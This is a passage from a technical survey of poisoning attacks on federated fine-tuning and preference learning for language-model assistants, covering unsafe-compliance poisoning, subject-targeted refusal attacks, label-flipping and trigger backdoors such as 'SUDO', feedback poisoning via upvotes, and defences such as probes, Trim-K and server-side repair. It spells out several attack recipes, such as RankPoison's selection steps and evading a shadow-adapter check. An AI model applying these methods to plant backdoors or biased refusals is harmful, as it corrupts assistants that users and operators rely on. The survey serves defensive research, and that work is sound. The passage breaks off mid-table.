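According to the paper's abstract, safety fell by 70% and existing defences raised it by at most 4%, but neither figure matches the paper's tables. The largest fall across all four combinations was 55 percentage points, from 66.2% to 11.4% on the judge's measure. The largest gain from a robust rule was 15 points, for DnC on the phrase test, but only 9% of those replies were safe on the judge's measure. Ordinary helpfulness scores changed little.

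One malicious client out of ten lowered the phrase-test rate from 79.0% to 54.8% with WildChat and BeaverTails. Using Krum made this case worse, with a rate of 47.7%. Mistral-7B, a different starting model, was just as vulnerable, and its rate fell from 89.8% to 45.8% with three attackers.

These tests put the robust rules at a disadvantage because the server picked only three clients per round. With three updates, Krum's condition $n > 2f+2$ allows no attackers. With three malicious clients among ten, two or more of the three picked are malicious in about 18% of rounds, and then even the median can be an attacker's value. Later experiments with every client in every round show that sampling explains only part of the problem.

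### Why the updates look alike

When an attacker teaches an image classifier to call cats dogs, its update pushes the model in the opposite direction from honest updates about cats. An unsafe example for a language model conflicts with the honest data much less. Instruction tuning minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of the answer (strictly, a word or piece of a word) and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. An honest client's example might be a request for a recipe with a clear list of steps as the answer. The malicious client's example is a harmful request with an equally clear and direct answer. Both teach the model to do what the user asks in fluent, well-ordered prose. In an answer of 200 words, the choice between complying and refusing mostly falls in the first few, and the rest of the answer calls for the same skills in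 both cases.

A simplified model shows what this does to a comparison of updates. Suppose honest client $i$ sends $c + e_i$, where $c$ is the part that all clients share and $e_i$ reflects that client's own subjects and style. An attacker sends $c + h$, where $h$ is the harmful part. If $h$ is as long as a typical $e_i$ and all these parts are at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between an attacker's update and an honest one is

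$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert h\rVert^2},$$

exactly the same as between two honest updates. Attackers resemble one another more closely because they share $h$, but so do honest users who share an interest.

Ye and colleagues checked this with ten clients, two for each of five datasets, of which three were ordinary and two unsafe. After 100 rounds, the attackers did not form a separate group when updates were compared by similarity. Krum gave zero weight to two clients, both honest.

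### Small adapters are enough

*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) found that training only a small adapter doesn't limit the harm. The experiments started with four safety-trained chat models that complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests. All 15 clients took part in every round. Up to five trained on unsafe examples, while the rest trained on medical or mathematical questions.

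With LoRA adapters, which had fewer than 1% as many parameters as the models, compliance with harmful requests exceeded 70% by round 20 in most cases. Two methods that train under 0.01% of the parameters still typically led to 40% to 60% compliance. One of them changes only the scaling numbers in the model's normalisation layers. The models also learned less medicine with these smaller methods, so choosing one for safety would mean losing some of the benefit of training.

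The tests of robust rules used Phi-3.5-Mini, which is small enough to plausibly run on a phone, and three of the 15 clients were attackers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the trained model complied with, so lower is better. ClippedClustering clips the updates and groups them by direction.

| Aggregation rule | All honest clients medical | All mathematical | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
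| Plain mean | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

Grouping by direction can therefore work when the honest clients all do the same thing. It fails once they differ, and an assistant's users ask about far more than the two subjects tested here. The failure probably occurs because medicine and mathematics differ more than honest and malicious clients do. In the mixed test, DnC's medical accuracy fell to 52.0%, below the 56.9% the model had before training, which suggests that DnC discarded medical clients and kept the attackers.

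Adapters may also introduce a vulnerability of their own. According to *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026), when a server aggregates an adapter's two thin matrices separately, attackers can change the model's behaviour while preserving its overall performance.

### Repairing the model at the server

Since the server can't tell which updates are bad, Ye and colleagues suggest repairing the combined adapter after the last round. The server trains it for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own, which pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. They tried three sources for these examples. The table gives the share of replies that the judge found safe, with the honest clients' data named first.

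| Source of the repair data | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 26.0% | 12.3% | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Existing dataset | 44.2% | 17.5% | 34.3% | 13.3% |
| Another language model | 84.2% | 82.1% | 83.1% | 72.5% |
| The attacked model itself | 72.9% | 57.7% | 72.7% | 62.1% |

Models repaired with data from another language model were safer than models that had never been attacked, which scored 66.2% and 43.3%. The generated attack and repair data drew on the same harmful questions, which could have made the repair look better than it was. But the repair worked equally well against attacks that used BeaverTails data, so this overlap was probably not the main reason for its success.

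The same repair raised a WildChat model with no attackers from 43.3% to 74.6%, about where the attacked models ended up. It seems to work as ordinary safety training that overrides whatever the clients taught the model about dangerous requests, good or bad. The server's operator therefore decides what the assistant refuses. Ye and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless questions, so the repaired models may also have become overcautious.

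Helpfulness was roughly stable when another model supplied the data, but in one combination it fell from 4.14 to 3.73 when the attacked model generated its own. Li, Ngai and colleagues found larger losses in performance when they tried later safety training on models that had learned a specialised task. Their three attackers stopped after the first five rounds, when the models complied with up to 57% of requests on one list and 65% on another. Further medical training by honest clients left these rates about the same, presumably because it did not train the models to answer dangerous questions differently. Four rounds of safety training then brought the rates below 10%, but one model lost up to 3% of its medical accuracy and 20% of its accuracy in mathematics.

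Attackers gain little from knowing about the repair if the server does it after training ends. If the assistant keeps learning from its users, attackers could try again in the next round, and the server would have to repeat the repair. Neither paper tested this.

### Teaching the assistant to refuse one subject

The repair works because the operator knows in advance that the assistant should refuse dangerous requests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes an attack for which the operator does not have such advance knowledge. The malicious clients teach the model to decline harmless questions about one subject or group of people but answer comparable questions about others. The refusals are polite and resemble those of an ordinary safety-trained assistant.

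In the main federated test, ten clients trained LoRA adapters for Llama2-7B over 30 rounds. All ten took part in every round, and the server took a plain average of their updates with no defence. The honest clients trained on general instructions, with about 3% safety examples. Al Mamun and colleagues ran the attack separately for four targets: men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. With 10% of the clients malicious, the model refused an average of 58.75% of questions about the target when the attackers only poisoned their data. The average rose to 66.25% when they also changed the training objective to give the target examples more weight. Al Mamun and colleagues call the second version model poisoning, although it is milder than sending an arbitrary vector. Refusals on other subjects stayed below 10%.

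A separate test added defences, with two malicious clients among ten and the Democratic Party as the only target. FreqFed filters updates by their frequency components, and Mesas filters them using a set of statistical tests. AlignIns compares each update's direction with that of the previous round's combined update.

| Defence | Refusals on the target, data poisoning | With changed objective |
|---|---|---|
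| None | 95% | 98% |
| Multi-Krum | 92% | 96% |
| FreqFed | 94% | 97% |
| Mesas | 93% | 96% |
| AlignIns | 91% | 94% |

No defence reduced refusals by more than four points. Multi-Krum had enough honest clients here to satisfy its condition, so sampling can't explain its failure. The figures from the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the second had twice as many attackers and a target that may have been easier or harder than the average. There is no evidence on how well one attacker in ten clients would do against these defences.

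Al Mamun and colleagues explain the failure by how little a model has to change in order to refuse. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's replies have the same probabilities as before and grows as they differ. Suppose the model refuses a question with probability $p$, and the attacker wants to raise this to $\alpha$. The smallest divergence that achieves it is

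$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

Raising a model's refusal rate from 1% to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 3.8 nats from the original model. Reaching 90% for a kind of answer that the model gives only once in 10,000 times requires about 8.0 nats, plus more if the wording within that kind of answer must also change. A safety-trained model can already refuse, so the attacker only has to make it do so in new contexts.

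Al Mamun and colleagues state that refusal requires a smaller change to the model if it already refuses at least as often as it gives the desired answer, or if the new answers need new wording, but the second condition isn't sufficient by itself. If an assistant already recommends a certain brand of painkiller in half its relevant answers, raising this to 90% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.37 nats. Even with small changes of wording, this would be a much smaller change than refusal. In preference learning, an attacker who wants to strengthen an existing tendency may therefore leave an even smaller trace.

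The divergence is between replies, whereas the server compares parameters. Even so, measurements of the adapters agree with the theory. In the runs with Multi-Krum, the refusal updates were closer to the previous round's shared model than the honest clients' updates were, while updates that taught the model to comply with harmful requests were further away. A rule that removes distant updates would tend to keep the refusal attack.

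Later training on clean data may not remove the refusals either. In a test without federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues further trained a poisoned model on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes through these examples, the model still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party and 27% about men. In another such test, they poisoned 1% of the initial training data and then trained the model as a medical assistant. It refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but very few of the same questions from others.

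The operator could still test for the poisoning by asking the finished model questions. If the model refuses 60% of harmless questions about a subject, the chance that it answers ten independent ones in a row is about 1 in 10,000. But the questions must cover the right subject, which may be narrow. In a centralised test limited to the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data produced a 73% refusal rate. Questions that only name the party might not reveal such an attack, so the operator would need to ask about each party's policy on each issue.

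### Detectors trained on known attacks

Two defences from 2026 train a detector to recognise unsafe updates. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, a paper at the language-processing conference ACL, generate honest and malicious updates in advance and use them to train a small classifier called a probe. The probe takes the changes to the $B$ matrices of the adapters in the model's first layer, scales them to length 1 to give a vector $\tilde x$, and computes

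$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde x + b),$$

where the vector $a$ and the number $b$ come from training. A result near 1 means that the update looks malicious.

The probe can succeed where comparing updates fails. In the simplified model, the harmful part $h$ is no larger than an honest client's peculiarities, so it doesn't stand out among the differences between clients. The probe can learn the direction of $h$ from labelled examples and ignore the other differences.

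Safe-FedLLM has three versions. The first checks the update after every local training step, and the second checks only the final one. In the third, each client also trains a "shadow" adapter, which the probe checks but the server never adds to the model. If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of the shadow's training steps, the server multiplies the client's weight in the average by $(1-\rho)^7$. A client with three of ten steps flagged keeps about 8% of its weight. If these factors average below 0.2, the server skips the round.

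The tests followed Ye and colleagues' design, with three malicious clients among ten, but used newer models. The table gives the judge's safety rates when the unsafe examples came from BeaverTails.

| Defence | Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 75.8% | 53.9% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Plain mean | 14.8% | 7.9% | 44.2% | 37.7% |
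| Multi-Krum | 20.6% | 4.4% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| DnC | 16.9% | 6.4% | 67.1% | 64.6% |
| Probe, final update | 66.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% | 75.8% |
| Probe, shadow adapter | 77.1% | 51.4% | 96.9% | 96.0% |

The shadow version restored almost all the lost safety. On Llama3.1-8B, it flagged at least 99% of malicious examples and fewer than 1% of honest ones, even when half the clients were malicious. On Qwen, the robust rule DnC recovered more than 20 points and did better than one version of the probe, so the earlier finding that robust rules barely help appears to depend on the model.

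Tao, Tian and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the defence, and the shadow version looks especially vulnerable to one. The client trains the shadow adapter itself, so a malicious client could train the shadow on ordinary examples and the real adapter on unsafe ones. Checking the final update avoids this problem, but the probe examines only the first layer, and an attacker could try to confine the harmful changes to other layers. The probe also had an advantage in these tests because its training examples came from the same datasets as the attacks. A probe trained on unsafe answers might not recognise updates that teach the model to refuse one subject.

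The method is also poorly suited to phones. All clients must start from the same random adapter that was used to train the probe, and a probe for one model may not work on another. The shadow adapter raised memory use in the tests from about 21 to 41 gigabytes. The versions without a shadow become less accurate as the shared model changes, so they fix each client's trust after 20 rounds. Trusted clients can then attack later, and in a large population most phones would not have taken part by then.

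*Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the probe works when the training task changes. Llama3.1-8B was trained on four safety subjects in turn, again with three of the ten clients malicious. The table gives the average safety rate, as scored by the judge, after each subject.

| Defence | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 41.3% | 59.4% | 42.9% | 52.6% |
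| Safe-FedLLM, every step | 85.3% | 93.5% | 53.1% | 93.7% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow adapter | 48.3% | 95.1% | 83.4% | 95.3% |
| Safe-FCL | 92.3% | 96.6% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The version that checks every step lost 40 points after the third subject and then recovered. The shadow version did badly on the first subject, before the task had changed, so its near-perfect detection in the original tests didn't carry over fully to new data. Safe-FCL retrains its detector for each subject, while limiting changes that would make it worse at detecting earlier attacks. It also compares each part of a client's adapter with past updates, and reduces a part's influence only if that part is unusual and the detector has already rated the client as suspicious. By the fourth subject, Safe-FCL led the shadow version by only 0.6 points.

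Retraining requires labelled examples of each new attack, which a server would rarely have before the attack. In these tests the attacks changed because the subjects changed, and the attackers did not try to fool the detector. Safe-FCL also evaluates clients using training runs that are separate from the updates they contribute, which could create the same vulnerability as the shadow adapter.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labelled attacks by examining only the changes to a model's normalisation layers. The server compares these changes with the median of clients' most recent ones. If the clients in a round seem to form two groups, it keeps the group closer to the median. With 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, the resulting models predicted text better than those from six other defences. But the attackers trained on wrong words, which conflicts with honest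 training much more obviously than training on fluent unsafe answers does. The threat model also expressly excludes attackers who imitate honest changes. Training adapters on phones would usually leave the normalisation layers frozen, so the server would have nothing to compare.

Some bad examples may also come from users who mean no harm. *FedDetox* (2026) has devices filter out toxic data before training, which helps with these users, though a malicious client could skip the filter. *ProtegoFed* (2026) reports that existing defences fail when poisoned examples are scattered across all clients, including honest ones. Rejecting whole clients would then exclude nearly everyone, so ProtegoFed looks for the poisoned examples within each client's data.

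## Clients that lie about what they prefer

A client that runs the correct software can still poison the assistant if its user picks the wrong draft on purpose.

### What one false choice does

Let $v$ be the direction in which a correctly labeled DPO pair pushes the model, and let $z$ be the model's reward for the user's choice minus its reward for the other response. The push is $\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v$ with the correct label and $-\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$ with the label swapped. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, swapping the label subtracts $\beta v$ from the push, whatever the value of $z$.

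Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) used this identity to build a theory of attacks in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They study log-linear models, which score a reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, $v$ is the difference between the two replies' features, so a flipped label adds the same vector at every stage of training. In a neural network, $v$ changes as the model learns.

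False labels have little effect when attackers spread them evenly over all subjects. Suppose every honest user prefers warm drafts and a share $f$ of all labels is false. Training converges where the gradients from honest and false labels cancel, at $(1-f)\,\sigma(-z)=f\,\sigma(z)$, which gives $\sigma(z)=1-f$. With 10% false labels, the model gives the warm draft a 90% chance of being preferred. Attackers gain more by concentrating false labels on a subject with few honest pairs, or on a trigger phrase that honest users never type.

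Checking an update's format, or whether the phone ran the right code, cannot catch a false label, because a user who sincerely preferred the other draft would have sent the same update. Late in training, a phone with many swapped labels may send an unusually long update, but so may the phone of an honest user with unusual tastes. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) points out that a client could even hand over its whole dataset, prove that it did every computation correctly, and still claim that its false choices were sincere.

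Ordinary users also have a reason to misreport. Someone who prefers the warm draft 60% of the time, and thinks the shared assistant is too curt, can pull it further toward warmth by choosing the warm draft every time than by answering truthfully.

### When false data can match a crafted update

Kairouz and colleagues had conjectured that sending crafted updates is strictly stronger than training on false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that for one class of systems the two can reach the same targets. In these systems, each client $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$ and all clients share a model $\rho$. Training minimises

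$$\sum_n \Big[\mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda\lVert \rho-\theta_n\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $D_n$ is the client's data and the second term keeps personal models close to the shared one. Clients send the server only the gradient of this second term, $2\lambda(\rho-\theta_n)$.

The theorem says that if a client can steer the shared model to some target by sending crafted gradients, it can also bring the model as close to that target as it likes with false data, and vice versa. The proof needs convex losses, a constant learning rate and crafted gradients that settle down to a limit. It also needs a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning: a client that supplies enough consistent data ends up with the personal model its data describe, whatever the other clients do. For the squared penalty above, the argument goes like this:

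1. The crafted gradients settle at some vector $g$ while the shared model settles at the target $\theta^\dagger$.
2. A client with the personal model $\theta^\dagger - g/(2\lambda)$ would send exactly $g$ without any tampering.
3. The attacker therefore invents data and labels them as that personal model would. With enough data, its phone learns the model and sends the harmful gradient by itself.

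Farhadkhani and colleagues proved the local learning property for linear and logistic regression. Log-linear DPO is a logistic regression on the vectors $v$, so the result should apply to it too. The result does not cover whole neural networks, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the behaviour, so the data don't determine a unique set of parameters. It can cover a network's last layer if the other layers are frozen and the attacker can find inputs with the features the attack needs.

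The amount of data an attacker needs depends heavily on how much the drafts differ. Suppose there is one parameter, for warmth, with ten honest users at +1 and an attacker who wants the shared model at −1. Because the shared model is the average of the personal ones, the attacker's personal model must reach −21. With $\lambda=1$ and pairs that differ by one unit of warmth, this takes about 50 billion choices of the curt draft, because the model soon predicts those choices almost perfectly and more of them barely change it. If the drafts differ by only 1/21 of a unit, about 3,100 choices are enough, because a consistent preference between two nearly identical drafts is evidence of a very strong taste.

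Farhadkhani and colleagues used the same trick on handwritten digits. Their attacker wanted every digit labelled as the next one up, against ten honest users with 6,000 images each. It generated random images that were hard for its crafted model to classify, and 2,000 of them, about 3% of all the data, were enough for an effective attack. A person would see that these images aren't digits, but in federated learning the images never reach the server. A malicious user of an assistant has less freedom to craft data, since the app writes the drafts.

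Replacing the squared distance with the unsquared distance was the most effective defence. Each client's pull on the shared model is then at most $\lambda$, however extreme its personal model is, much as in the geometric median. This change stopped the crafted-gradient attack, which had taken over the shared model under the squared penalty.

No defence can completely remove the influence of false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that an earlier impossibility result also applies to data poisoning. If $F$ of $N$ clients are attackers, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the honest average will be less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With 10% attackers, this limit is one ninth of that disagreement, even if the honest users supply unlimited data.

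### Flipped labels in pooled data

The experiments on language models used preference data stored in one place. In the first, attackers wanted an assistant to write longer answers, which cost more to produce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset, trained a reward model on it, and then used that to train LLaMA-7B. Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip:

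1. It keeps only pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one.
2. It discards pairs that a clean reward model scores far apart, since flipping those would damage safety and attract attention.
3. From the rest, it flips the pairs with the largest difference in length.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues flipped random pairs from those left after the first step.

| Labels | Average length | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
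|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random | 74 tokens | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 86 tokens | 73.1% | 9.9% |

Choosing the pairs made the attack stronger and harder to notice. Skipping the second step raised the share of longer answers to 82.4%, but also the share of harmful ones to 16.7%. As a defence, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of examples with the highest training loss. The model still wrote longer answers 65.3% of the time, and harmful answers rose to 12.0%, so the filter probably removed useful safety examples.

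RankPoison assumes that the attacker can read the whole dataset. No client can do that, but a client can apply the same three steps to its own pairs. Comparing lengths requires no model, and for the second step an off-the-shelf harmfulness classifier worked about as well as the clean reward model.

The choice of pairs matters even more in DPO, because a false label gets a weight closer to 1 when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wider reward gap. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model on clean data, then flipped the pairs it ranked correctly by the widest gap. They also added a trigger to the end of each poisoned request, so that the model would become harmful only when a request contained the trigger. The table gives GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B's triggered answers after five passes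 through the data.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) did as much harm when selected as 4% did when chosen at random. The advantage of selection was smaller on a second measure, based on a clean reward model, where 0.5% selected scored 2.46, compared with 0.36 for 1% at random and 3.02 for 4% at random.

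Without a trigger, the attack had to corrupt far more of the data. Flipping a selected 25% of the pairs did about as much harm as flipping a random 50%, which makes the labels no better than coin tosses. An attacker therefore needs a large share of the data to make an assistant harmful for everyone, but very little to plant a hidden trigger.

The best pairs to flip also depend on the model. Mistral and Gemma had 22% of them in common, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. This protects a developer who keeps the model secret, but a federated server sends the current model to its clients, so each client can calculate the reward gaps on its own pairs.

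### How the effect grows with the share

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 21 language models under the same attacks, using DPO and the trigger "What do you think?" In one attack, they rewrote the preferred reply in 3% of the pairs so that it mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The trigger raised the share of replies that mentioned the target by less than 1 percentage point on average for Yi-1.5-9b, but by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. The average increase ranged from 4 to 37 points among models with up to 4 billion parameters, the most plausible ones for a phone, and larger models were not consistently safer.

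This attack involves more than lying about a preference, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the poisoned replies. In the other main attack, Fu and colleagues only swapped labels. They took 5% of the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset and marked the reply that was worse in one respect, such as helpfulness, as the better one. With the trigger, helpfulness fell by between 21% and 58%, depending on the model, while truthfulness fell by at most 20% and honesty by at most 12%. Without the trigger, scores usually changed by less than 2%, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack.

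Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the share $f$ of replies that mentioned the brand approximately followed

$$\log f = 143\,r - 7.41.$$

For this trigger, the formula suggests that a small share of poison has little effect, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. The formula gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at $r=1\%$, 4.5% at 3% and 78% at 5%. Because the growth is exponential, a limit that keeps attackers at 3% instead of 5% prevents most of the harm. Small shares can have a much larger effect with a better trigger. When "SUDO" replaced the everyday question, 3% poison raised Tesla mentions in the same model by 97 points instead of 6.

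Training methods designed for mislabelled data helped little. In a test of label swaps on Llama-2-7b, rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy preferences, reduced the average damage from 30.0 to 28.6 points. IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, reduced it to 22.7. Noise-tolerant methods mostly assume random errors, but these attackers all make the same error.

### Poisoning by thumbs-up

A lying user can teach an assistant falsehoods even when the app writes both drafts. The user can only reward replies the assistant gives, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can ask the assistant to flip a coin and give a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then upvote the false one. The attacker can add the real question at the end of the request so that the lesson carries over to ordinary use. *FDI* (2024) had earlier demonstrated attacks on code-writing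 assistants through their feedback channel.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They mostly used KTO, a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes instead of paired comparisons. One false fact was about an invented animal, the "wag". Given a true and a false statement about it, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 65% afterwards. In another test, it chose false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%.

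These results overstate what users would see. With two options, picking at random already gives 50%. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model did not repeat the invented facts or the fake news even with 40% of 5,000 examples poisoned. With half of 10,000 poisoned, it repeated them in 16% of answers. Insecure code was a much easier target. With 10% of 2,000 examples poisoned, 60% of the model's programs turned off a standard security check. The model could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. The attack on invented facts was much weaker under DPO than under KTO, at 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

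In Hillel and colleagues' most worrying result, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, because most honest feedback is about other things and doesn't contradict them. PoisonBench's results can't show which matters more, since the number and the share rise together in a dataset of fixed size. If Hillel and colleagues are right, gaining honest users doesn't by itself make an assistant safer on obscure subjects.

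### How many false labels are enough

Two theoretical studies ask how many labels an attacker needs to teach a log-linear model a policy of the attacker's choice. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds pairs and can construct any pair it likes. With no honest data, the number needed under DPO is about

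$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ is the target, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. With $\lambda=1$ and a distance of 10, that is 360 pairs. Doubling the distance quadruples the number.

The number of pairs an attacker must add is much less certain when the dataset also contains honest pairs. Nika and colleagues prove that adding a number proportional to the size of the honest dataset is sufficient, but their lower bound subtracts that size. With 1,000 honest pairs, the bound in the example is −640, so the theory does not rule out that a few well-chosen pairs could be enough. Nika and colleagues also found that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to training through a reward model, as the target gets further from the reference.

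Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who flips existing labels. Each flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient, so the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors cancel the honest gradient $g^\dagger$ at the target. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each flip contributes at most $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. Some targets are out of reach altogether, because no combination of the available pairs points the right way. Deciding whether a target is reachable is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In practice an attacker can use a greedy search that repeatedly flips the label whose vector best fits what is left to cancel.

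An attacker needs fewer pairs if it can flip honest labels than if it can only add new pairs. Suppose 100 honest pairs all favour warm drafts, and the attacker wants the model to favour curt ones by a reward gap of 2, which means preferring them 88% of the time. Flipping labels takes 88 flips. Adding pairs takes 739, because all the honest pairs remain in the data. Both attacks can happen on users' devices. Malware can flip labels by reversing real users' choices, while fake accounts only add pairs.

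### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026), by the same team, proposes a defence. Flipping a pair's label has an effect of size $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, which is the same for either label, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$ and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

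Suppose there are $N$ pairs and at most $K$ of the labels are false. The gradient that Trim-K uses then differs from the clean one by at most

$$B + \frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K},$$

where $s_{(K+1)}$ is the largest effect among the remaining pairs and $B$ is the error from discarding honest data. If training also stays within a bounded region around the reference model, the final model stays within a fixed distance of the clean one however long training runs. The guarantee applies only to log-linear models and fails if the developer sets $K$ too low.

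The guarantee that a developer can calculate for Trim-K in advance is never better than the guarantee with no defence. The developer can't measure $B$ without clean labels, so they have to rely on the paper's upper bound for it. That bound is at least the sum of the $K$ largest effects divided by $N$, which is already the most that $K$ flips can do to ordinary DPO. Trim-K therefore helps only if the discarded pairs resemble the rest.

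In the tests, attackers flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 training pairs from SHP, the Reddit dataset that Wu and colleagues also used. Performance was measured by KL divergence from a model trained on clean data, where 0 is perfect. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest effects, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. But in that test it removed every false label, because it ranks pairs the same way the attacker does. Against the greedy targeted attack, the divergence fell only from 0.130 to 0.118. Both tests included a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When attackers flipped less than 20% of the labels, the defence could do more harm than good.

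A federated server can't rank pairs it never receives. It could instead send out a threshold and have each phone drop pairs whose $s_i$ exceeds it, though nobody has tested this. A client that lies only about its preferences still runs the correct software, so it would apply the threshold.

### From pairs to people

Most of these experiments give the share of poisoned pairs, but a server has to deal with clients. If a share $m$ of clients is malicious and each supplies $k$ times as many pairs as an honest client, their share of the data is

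$$\frac{mk}{mk+(1-m)}.$$

If 1% of clients lie and each sends ten times the usual number of pairs, they contribute $0.1/1.09$, or about 9.2%, of all pairs. The table applies the formula in reverse to the shares in the experiments.

| Experiment | Poisoned pairs or examples | Clients needed, usual number of pairs | Clients needed, ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
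| Hillel and colleagues, fake news | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Fu and colleagues, brand mentions | 3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |

Among a million users, 0.05% is 500 people. These equivalents are rough because none of the four experiments was federated. Al Mamun and colleagues tested a refusal attack in a federated setting, using instruction data. Refusals rose as the malicious share of clients grew from 1% to 20%. At 20%, general helpfulness and safety also began to fall, which might alert an operator.

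In federated averaging, the server can keep very active attackers from gaining extra weight by counting at most $c$ pairs from each user, which replaces $n_k$ by $\min(n_k, c)$. If $c$ is the usual number of pairs per user, 1% of clients again have about 1% of the weight. However, the limit also discards data from active honest users. In the summarisation data that Wu and colleagues used, a limit at the average of 1,752 comparisons per person would discard 11,233 comparisons from the most active person alone, or 12% of the dataset.

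Fake accounts get round the limit, and Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion of them in 2019 alone.

Attackers can also use all their pairs on one subject. Suppose 1,000 clients supply 30 pairs each, ten of the clients are malicious, and one honest pair in 1,000 is about painkillers. The 990 honest clients supply about 30 painkiller pairs, while the ten attackers can supply 300, or 91% of the total, without exceeding the limit. If the software accepted only one pair per user on any subject, the attackers' share would fall to about 25%, and the honest clients would outvote them if they all agreed. But the phone would have to recognise which pairs are about the same subject, and an attacker could promote the same brand in separate requests about headaches, back pain and fever.

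## Checking updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation shows the server only the total of the updates, so any check on a single client needs extra cryptography, extra trust or some loss of privacy.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) introduces the protocol that many later systems build on. Each pair of clients agrees on a set of random numbers, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

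Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 7, 4 and 9 for one parameter, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B agree on the mask 31, A and C on 58, and B and C on 12.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +31 + 58 | 96 |
| B | 4 | −31 + 12 | 85 |
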